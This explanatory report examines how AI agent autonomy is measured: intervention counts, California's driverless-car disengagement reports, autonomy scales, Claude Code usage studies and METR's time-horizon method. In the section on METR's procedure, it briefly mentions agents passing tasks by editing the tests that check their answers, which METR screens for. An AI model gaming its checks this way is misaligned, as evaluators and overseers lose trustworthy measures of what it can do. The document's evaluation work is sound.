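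Suppose a researcher can leave an AI agent alone for two hours and then needs ten minutes to check and redirect it. The fan-out, or the number of such agents the researcher can supervise at once, is 1 + 120/10 = 13. A more advanced agent might run for four hours but produce so much material that the researcher needs 40 minutes to catch up. Its fan-out is 1 + 240/40 = 7, although its neglect time has doubled. An intervention rate would not show this drop, because a ten-second approval and an afternoon of debugging each count as one intervention.

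The real number would be lower than 13. Crandall and colleagues note that a person returning to a robot needs time to work out what it has been doing, and its performance may keep falling in the meantime. Olsen and Goodrich add that each extra robot gives the operator more to remember, which makes every interaction harder.

Neglect time can also be misleading by itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also describe robots that run alone for long periods but need so much reprogramming to improve that people spend far more time on them than the robots spend working unattended.

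Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, a 2007 framework from the US standards agency NIST, accounts for the difficulty of the work by rating a system on the complexity of its mission, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. NIST gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but is not highly autonomous in any interesting sense. Averaging the three ratings would give a single index, but NIST thinks it would probably be too simple. Judging AI agents only by their intervention rate would similarly overrate the autonomy of agents that do simple tasks.

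### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest experience of using intervention counts to oversee an autonomous technology. From 2014, the state required companies testing driverless cars on public roads to report their mileage and "disengagements" every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take control immediately for safety.

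Dividing miles driven by the number of disengagements gives a simple score. Waymo's rose from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in a year, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate of any company in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or about 13,000 miles per disengagement.

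Comparing companies was harder. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) found about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles for Waymo and Cruise over two years of testing, and about 0.6 for Zoox. But the reports did not record road types, so the gap could partly reflect where each company drove. As *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* points out, some companies also left out takeovers they considered unnecessary, which improved their scores.

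Companies could also improve their scores by driving in easier places. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief technology officer, argued that the metric encouraged this, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of caution or as a courtesy to other road users. Waymo said the metric gave no relevant insight into its cars' capabilities, Claims Journal (2020) reported. Both companies had an interest in weaker reporting rules, but their criticism was more than an excuse for poor results, since they had some of the best scores and Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134 percent.

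The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports as a record of each company's activity, not a basis for comparing companies. The reports excluded simulations, private roads and testing in other states. They also excluded driving under deployment permits, so a company's mileage dropped out of the reports as the company moved from testing to commercial service.

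California abolished disengagement reports in new rules adopted on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights" and had included precautionary and routine interventions. Under the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, companies must instead report each time a test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. The monthly reports give the time, place and causes of each failure. This requirement took effect in late August, 120 days after the rules did.

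Companies also have to report their mileage, hard braking, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves or drives it. These reports capture some failures that a count of test drivers' takeovers would miss, because a driverless car has no test driver.

The new rules are meant to separate necessary interventions from optional ones by cause rather than outcome. A company must report a takeover after a malfunction even if its simulations predict that nothing bad would have happened without it. This stops companies from using favourable simulations to remove events from the record, though they still have to judge whether a malfunction prompted the takeover. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also warns that comparisons between reporting periods must account for the change in what companies measure.

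An AI company that had to publish its "hours per intervention" would face the same temptations. It could raise the number without making its agents any better at research by giving them easier tasks, classifying corrections as optional, or asking staff to save their comments for the end of each run.

### Scales of autonomy and scores from code

Instead of counting interventions, some researchers classify agents by the role that people play. The approach is old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. For AI agents, the framework adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, which name the user's role:

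| Level | User's role | How the user takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, with the agent helping on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off important actions and resolves problems that the agent cannot |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can only shut the agent down |

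Other scales name the AI's role rather than the user's, which can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues in which level 2, "AI as a consultant", means that the AI contributes only when a person asks. At level 3 in the table above, the user is the consultant and the agent does most of the work.

The levels distinguish the kinds of intervention well but do not limit their number. A level 4 agent might ask for approval once a month or every two minutes. eVTOL News, an aviation publication, rejects such scales because, it argues, a system either performs a task autonomously or has supervision. That may be true of a single step, but an agent can perform some of a research project's thousands of steps alone and need help with others.

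*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* also proposes that an outside body, such as AISI or METR, issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment, because either change could alter how often and why the agent involves its user.

Evaluators can also score autonomy from an agent's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* rates five features as indicating lower, middle or higher autonomy: the actions an agent can take, the environment it runs in, how its steps are organised, when it consults a human, and how well people can observe it. The researchers tested this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. AutoGen's human-input setting has three values. "Always" makes the agent ask for input after every step, "terminate" lets it continue until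 someone tells it to stop, and "never" means it does not wait for anyone.

Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy rating for human involvement. Three people rated the code and agreed fairly well overall, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was about the same for human involvement, at 0.65, but only 0.30 for the agent's possible actions. This was partly because developers can add their own tools, which are hard to assess from the code.

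Inspecting an agent's code can show when it is supposed to consult someone, but not how often it will do so on a real project or how much the answers will help. It can also overstate the amount of supervision, because an application may have one agent that talks to the user while many others work without any human input. The researchers were unsure how to compare an agent that needs approval after every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several ways to find information, and suggested that the answer may depend on which actions require approval.

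## How often do people intervene in practice, and how long do agents run alone?

Coding agents mostly work in short bursts, and people still take part in most of the research that agents do at AI companies. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents or tools for managing them. These companies can see how long a run lasts and when a user steps in, but they can less easily tell whether the agent needed the help.

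### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

Anthropic's February 2026 study used two datasets from late 2025 and early 2026. One covered interactive sessions of Claude Code, which the company could follow from start to finish. The other was a sample of almost a million tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The company could not link those calls into sessions, so only the Claude Code data show how long an agent ran. For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude classified them and the researchers checked its classifications against internal data where possible.

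The median turn, or stretch of work before Claude stopped, stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Many short turns are probably small requests that Claude completed, so a short turn is not a sign that Claude needed help.

The main change was among very long turns. The longest 0.1 percent lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025. By early January 2026 that cut-off had risen to over 45 minutes, and it then fell to about 42. The cut-off applies to single turns, and some turns may have lasted much longer, so it doesn't measure the longest autonomous work sessions, which The Decoder described as nearly doubling.

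The dip after mid-January may have had nothing to do with the agent. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers with shorter turns would lower the cut-off even if the original users hadn't changed their behaviour. For example, if one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes and newcomers double the number of turns without adding any long ones, the share falls to one in two thousand. Anthropic also suggests that people went back from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as showing a rebound when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

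Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session across all their sessions, but the doubled success rate covers only the most difficult of four task categories. Claude assigned the categories and judged whether each task had succeeded, so its mistakes could affect the result. A doubling could mean a rise from 10 to 20 percent or from 40 to 80 percent, and only the second would make it sensible to leave Claude unsupervised on a difficult task.

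### Why experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

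These habits are consistent with each other. Users who approve every step can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the main way to change what the agent is doing. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The change makes a large difference to an intervention count, even if the agent is the same. Suppose each turn contains 20 actions that need approval. Over 100 turns, a new user who approves them one by one gives 2,000 approvals and interrupts 5 times. An experienced user with automatic approval gives no approvals and interrupts 9 times. Interruptions almost double, but total interventions drop from 2,005 to 9.

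Learning may not be the whole explanation. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and some people probably change the default setting just because they find it annoying. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be keener on agents than those who gave up after ten. These figures also exclude the time people spend watching. Someone who closely watches a 40-minute run without interrupting saves no time, even though the run counts as having no interventions.

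Customers' own agents showed a similar pattern. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has thousands. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### When Claude stops to ask

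Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It also asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude sorted samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause, and these were the most common:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or supply technical details it lacked | 32% |
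| To get test results or other diagnostic details | 21% | Claude had stalled, was taking too long or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Users gave Claude context or corrections in only about a third of interruptions. At least 19 percent of interruptions happened because users had what they needed, wanted to take over or had changed their minds. An interruption rate therefore overstates how often the agent was failing.

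Some of Claude's own stops also have little to do with its ability. A company could prevent most password requests by giving the agent access in advance. Other questions may be unnecessary, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. The numbers also depend on product features such as Plan Mode, which has Claude propose a plan before it starts work.

A developer could reduce the number of stops by training an agent to guess rather than ask. Anthropic instead trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. If answers to an agent's questions counted as interventions under a threshold, an agent that guesses would rate as more autonomous than one that asks, even if its guesses were often wrong.

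### Could agents handle more autonomy than people give them?

Anthropic thinks models can handle more autonomy than users give them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily between model releases. If capability alone determined how long agents worked, the length of these turns should have jumped whenever a better model came out. Anthropic infers from the steady rise that users were learning to trust abilities the models already had.

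But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could also produce a steady rise. The chart's seven-day average would also smooth out some of the jumps. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code use at companies that use Jellyfish's software-analytics tools, separated the results by model. With Opus 4.6, the cut-off for the longest 0.1 percent of turns stayed at roughly 70 to 100 minutes. With Opus 4.7, it started lower in mid-March 2026, rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, and settled near 90 by late April. Users seem to have tried longer runs with the new model and then largely gone back to their old habits.

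Anthropic's internal results have a similar problem. The company released new models between August and December 2025, so its staff may have intervened less because the models got better. In that case, the drop in interventions would not show that the old models could have done more.

The study also compares its 42-minute cut-off with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable and says in a footnote that it does not try to reason across them. In the main text, however, it takes the two together as evidence that people give models less latitude than the models can handle.

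The comparison doesn't support this conclusion, because the five hours are human time and the 42 minutes are clock time. If an agent works about seven times as fast as a person, it will finish a five-hour task in

$$\frac{300 \text{ minutes}}{7} \approx 43 \text{ minutes}$$

At about seven times human speed, an agent could complete a task that takes a human five hours in a 42-minute turn, leaving no autonomy unused. At twice human speed, the same task would take two and a half hours, and the longest turns would be short by comparison. The speedup depends on the task, and nobody has measured it for these turns.

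The two figures also describe different work. METR gives models tasks of many lengths to find where they start to fail, while Claude Code users bring whatever they need done, which is rarely a five-hour task. METR's figure applies at a 50 percent success rate, but the length of a turn does not show whether the result was good. A turn can also end because Claude asks a question that the user could answer in seconds, and the work then continues in a new turn.

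Anthropic could test its claim more directly by turning on automatic approval for a random selection of willing users and comparing their results with everyone else's. If their work was just as good, the manual approvals were unnecessary. There is probably some overhang, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default and users refuse only some. But the study doesn't show how large the overhang is, or whether it would remain if users needed the agent to succeed 95 percent of the time.

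### What happens during a long turn

In the Jellyfish data, the median session lasted one minute, 1 percent lasted more than 27 minutes, and 0.1 percent lasted more than 94 minutes. The median is consistent with Anthropic's 45 seconds because Jellyfish's method records even the shortest turn as one minute. The 94 minutes are more than double Anthropic's 42, but this is weak evidence that sessions are getting longer, since the users are different.

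Some of the longest runs involved very little work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that had run for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks. Another checked something every ten minutes and produced no output. Work on data pipelines and user interfaces ran long mainly because of waiting, while work on login and security features had the least idle time. Runs on AI and machine-learning features were long because of the time needed to train models and validate experiments. An agent doing AI research would often wait in the same way, and faster computers could shorten its runs without any change to the agent.

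Jellyfish concludes that long-running agents are more productive. Turns in the longest 0.1 percent produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as turns in the shortest 90 percent. But the published percentiles imply that the shorter turns averaged at most about four minutes, so the longest turns lasted more than 20 times as long. Agents therefore probably produced no more commits per minute in the longest turns than in the shorter ones, and perhaps far fewer. Long runs may still save human time if nobody has to watch them.

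In the same data, people seem to supervise long runs less. A person was active for at most 30 percent of the time in 83 percent of the longest turns, compared with 9 percent of the shortest. Part of this difference arises because activity is measured as a share of the turn's length. One minute of human activity is half of a two-minute turn but only about 1 percent of a 94-minute one, so a user who gives the same amount of help will appear to supervise the longer turn much less.

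Long turns with little supervision added about 11,800 lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for long turns with close supervision. Supervision may slow agents down, people may step in when a run is going badly, or the closely supervised tasks may have needed less code. Jellyfish could not tell which, and it could not distinguish users who interrupted an agent from users who gave it more information. Line counts also don't measure code quality.

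### Who leads the research at AI companies?

Coding sessions from thousands of businesses are weak evidence about AI research, so data from inside AI companies are more relevant to a threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes between carrying out a task and choosing it. New employees usually carry out tasks that someone else has specified. More experienced employees receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but it is still much weaker at choosing goals.

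An agent could therefore work most of the hours spent on research while people made most of the important decisions. Anthropic tries to capture this by estimating the share of its AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision. Its estimate for August was 26 percent. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the figure alongside new measurements of the pace of AI development.

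Anthropic's new measurements are more informative than the evidence it relied on at the start of the year. Its February judgment about automated research rested primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A share of work can be tracked from month to month. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor the new measurements from inside the company, and it expects the numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.

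Still, "high-level supervision" is not the same as no interventions. A supervisor who discusses results with an agent every morning might be giving high-level supervision, and so might one who reads a single report at the end of the month. The share also depends on how one divides up the work. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 projects, and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 would each take a person one hour, and the other 74 would each take ten, then AI leads 26 percent of the projects but only

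$$\frac{26 \times 1}{26 \times 1 + 74 \times 10} \approx 3.4\%$$

of the work measured in human time. The gap would run the other way if AI led the largest projects.

Benjamin Todd, a writer quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. A rise from 1 to 26 percent in five months makes his forecast hard to dismiss. But people are likely to hand over the easiest work first, and Claude's weakness at choosing goals could make the last part of the research much slower to automate than the first.

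Google measured code changes instead. In its October 2026 report, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Agents made 11.9 percent of changes alone in September, up from 7.5 percent in April. AI can write most of the code while people remain involved in most changes, because an engineer who describes a change, lets an agent write all of it and then asks for one correction has still contributed.

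These numbers fit with Google's finding that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole. If the changes agents made alone would have taken as much human time as average changes, and people spent as long as before on the rest, the speed-up could be at most

$$\frac{1}{0.88} \approx 1.14$$

The real effect could be larger, because agents also save people time on changes they make with people. It could be smaller if agents worked alone only on trivial changes, or if writing code never limited the pace of the research.

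Two measurements are too few to project when agents will make most changes alone. The share would reach half in 2030 if it kept growing by 4.4 percentage points every five months, but around the start of 2028 if it kept growing by the same proportion. Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is not evidence that it is ahead of Google, whose figure is 11.9 percent. Google's figure excludes any change that a person steered, while Anthropic's allows high-level supervision and covers research in general rather than code changes.

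Human help can also shift to work that neither measure would detect. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees were turning to "meta-work", such as building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring groups of agents. An employee who spends a day improving such a tool might prevent dozens of later interventions, so the agents would seem to need less help even though the employee had spent a day helping them.

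### Publicised long runs

Companies often announce how long their agents have run. In September 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stayed focused for more than 30 hours on complex tasks. Two months later, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but METR estimated that the model's 50 percent horizon was only 2 hours 42 minutes. Both figures can be correct because an agent can spend a day waiting for tests, retrying failed approaches or working through many small tasks. Someone who knew only about the 24-hour run would probably overestimate the difficulty of the work that the model could do reliably. The announcements also show only that such long runs were possible at least once, and calculating a success rate would require counting the long runs that failed.

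Google's *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, October 2026) gives a more detailed account of an 11-hour run. An agent worked unattended to speed up Google's open-source software for building agents, which spans nearly 800 files and has almost 17,000 automated tests. Speeding up existing code is harder than writing a new program because the cause of a slowdown may be in a different file from the symptom. The agent cut the time needed to prepare long sessions by about 40 percent and made the software load 21 percent faster from a cold start.

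The engineers helped before and after the overnight run but did not have to help during it. Beforehand, they wrote the agent's prompts and gave it files of rules to follow. In the morning, they reviewed its work, accepting two optimisations and rejecting four. If each optimisation counts as a task, the agent succeeded a third of the time. The run can still be worthwhile, since reviewing six proposals is probably quicker than finding two good ones from scratch. An agent that applied all six without review would have been more autonomous, but it would have made four changes to the software that the engineers did not want.

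The run shows that an agent can do useful work on a large codebase for 11 hours on its own. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Google chose the example to promote a new model. Speeding up software is also easier to check than most research. An agent can measure whether a program has become faster, but it often has no such test for whether a research question is worth asking or an explanation is correct.

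Duration is even harder to interpret when agents work in teams. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini, describes using 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost roughly $20,000. The compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system, and it passed about 99 percent of the tests in most of the standard suites that Carlini tried. But it relied on an existing compiler for one step needed to start Linux on some processors, and the programs it produced ran slowly.

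Two weeks was the length of the project, not of any agent's run. Even if all 16 agents had worked day and night, the average session could have lasted only about

$$\frac{16 \times 14 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{2{,}000} \approx 2.7 \text{ hours}$$

A simple program started a new session whenever an agent finished the last one, so the project could continue for as long as someone paid for it.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment in which the agents worked, and did not direct them step by step. At one point, all the agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux and kept overwriting one another's fixes. He changed the testing set-up to use an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each agent could look for bugs in a different part. A log of messages to the agents would not have recorded this change as an intervention, even though it got them all working again.

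## How is a time horizon measured, and where does it stand?

METR's time horizon reflects how difficult an agent's tasks are, not how long the agent runs. By November 2026, the leading models had a horizon of about a working week on tasks that a program can check, and that horizon was doubling every three to four months. The same models did worse on work that needs judgment.

METR's agents get no human help, so a time horizon describes their performance with zero interventions, but it doesn't require them to run for any minimum time.

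### From tasks to a curve

METR starts by collecting tasks. The suite it released in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take humans from one second to more than 20 hours. The suite is made up of 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a broader collection called HCAST, and 5 AI research problems from RE-Bench. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. A typical long task might be to debug a complex system in which each fix reveals another problem.

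The next step is to time people. METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take 1, 2 and 4 hours, the geometric mean is

$$\sqrt[3]{1 \times 2 \times 4} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

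The ordinary average would be higher, at 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) counts about four human attempts for a typical task and finds that 29 percent of tasks rely on an expert's estimate.

METR then prepares the agent by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, choosing the software that connects the model to its tools, and fixing failures unrelated to ability. After that, the agent attempts each task in the main suite about six times, within limits on time and the amount of text it can process.

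An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing it, for example by editing the test that checks its answer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such cheating in the records. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time of a task. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when human time is on a logarithmic scale:

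$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures as probable as possible. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of one problem don't count as much as twenty unrelated problems. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

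$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

METR's original estimates for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and about 26 minutes at 80 percent, imply a slope of about 0.83, which determines the rest of the curve:

| Human time of the task | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
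| 40 hours | 8% |

GPT-5's chance of completing a task falls as the task gets longer. The curve is steepest at 2 hours 17 minutes and flattens towards either end without reaching 100% or zero, so GPT-5 has some chance of failing a five-minute task and of completing a week-long one.

METR estimates the uncertainty in a time horizon by repeatedly drawing random samples of task families, tasks and attempts from its data and refitting the curve each time. The middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval. The interval shows how much the horizon might change with a different selection of similar tasks, but it doesn't account for errors in the human completion times.

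### How the estimates have changed

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) introduced the measure and found that the time a task takes humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a 50 percent horizon of just under an hour, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

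In January 2026, METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, in many cases because a description was confusing or the scorer was easy to cheat. On the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 percent, to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

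None of those models had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty from the old ones, and considers the new suite better overall. If a company had set its threshold at "a 50 percent horizon of three hours", GPT-5 would have been below it in December and above it in January.

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on March 3, 2026. The software had been penalising steep slopes, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. In a review of its modelling assumptions later that month, METR (2026) reported that the correction had shortened the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. The first four rows of this table predate the correction:

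| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (earliest version tested) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

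The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). It is so wide because by early 2026 METR had few tasks left that the model failed, and it needs many to find where an agent's success rate drops to 50 percent. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and none would take more than 30 hours. METR had successfully timed people on just 5 of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

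Because there was so little data on long tasks, small decisions about the analysis had large effects. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The five RE-Bench problems accounted for almost all of the drop. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did well on other optimisation problems. The longer horizon may therefore fairly describe its ability at optimisation research, but it depends heavily on five tasks.

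Failures on easy tasks can also distort the result. METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data so that the model appeared to succeed on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's success rate, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could stay high through the short tasks and then fall more steeply.

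METR tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. For Claude Opus 4.6, the resulting 50 percent horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5, and most were shorter than the official figure. Nearly all reasonable choices gave estimates within the published confidence interval, and METR concluded that the choice of tasks matters more than the analysis.

On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. In mid-2026 the chart had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, because METR doesn't have the capacity to test every model. METR also publishes some results long after it starts the measurement, so a government that relied on the chart might not learn that a model had crossed a threshold until months after the model's release.

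### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that these capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks.

The leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information, a technology news site, for this figure and names OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as one of the models. The article does not give a success rate, but METR's headline figures are normally for a 50 percent success rate, and the horizon at 80 percent would be much shorter.

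The doubling time was about 3.6 months. Growth at that pace over a year is

$$2^{12/3.6} \approx 10$$

so a one-week horizon would become a ten-week horizon. The March 2025 estimate of seven months implies only about a threefold increase in a year. Most of the change in the estimated pace came before November, however. The January suite already gave a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure is evidence that the fast trend has continued, not that it has sped up again.

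Even people who follow these measurements closely have underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and gave only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40. It reached roughly 40 hours more than a month before the end of the year.

The one-week figure is much less certain than the trend, because the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. On earlier tasks with both an estimate and measured times, METR calculated that 80 percent of estimates were within a factor of four of the true value, so a task estimated at 40 hours could easily take 10. Even timing one person leaves a lot of uncertainty, since 80 percent of individual attempts were within a factor of about three of the true value.

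Errors in the human times affect the horizon more than its growth rate. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another. With an error of that size, a 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere between 17 and 92 hours.

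The same analysis found that taking failed human attempts into account would lengthen the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than ten hours, but METR discards that information. METR (2026), in a note on the limitations of time horizons, explains that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. The trend itself could also be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out with the available data.

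### Tasks that need judgment

The update also tested models on work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's own researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

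The models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". That rating is consistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, because a design can be just about competent and still not be worth a researcher's time. Researchers also discard many of their own ideas, so it would help to know how many human designs pass the same review.

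This result matters for research autonomy because designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, and it requires deciding what is worth measuring and noticing if a test would measure something else. If a threshold specified only a 40-hour horizon, GPT-6 Astra's success on week-long programming tasks would count towards it, whether or not the model could choose a useful project for the week.

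Training probably explains part of the gap. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for good results, which works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. Rewarding a good choice of research direction is much harder because the result may be unclear for months. METR notes that developers can use any automatically graded task for training. Models therefore get a lot of practice at the kinds of tasks that are easiest to benchmark, and their benchmark scores overstate how well they do on other tasks.

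There are still too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### What the horizon leaves out

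An agent with a one-week horizon cannot necessarily do a week of a researcher's normal work, even when that researcher writes software all week.

The people METR timed had never seen the task before, so they had about as much context as a freelancer or new employee. Someone who already knew the code might finish in a fraction of the time, and METR notes that top engineers, such as those at AI laboratories, would also be faster than the professionals it hired. A task rated at 40 hours might take an experienced Anthropic engineer two or three days. The agent lacks context too, so it is fair to compare it with a freelancer, but replacing the experienced engineer is harder.

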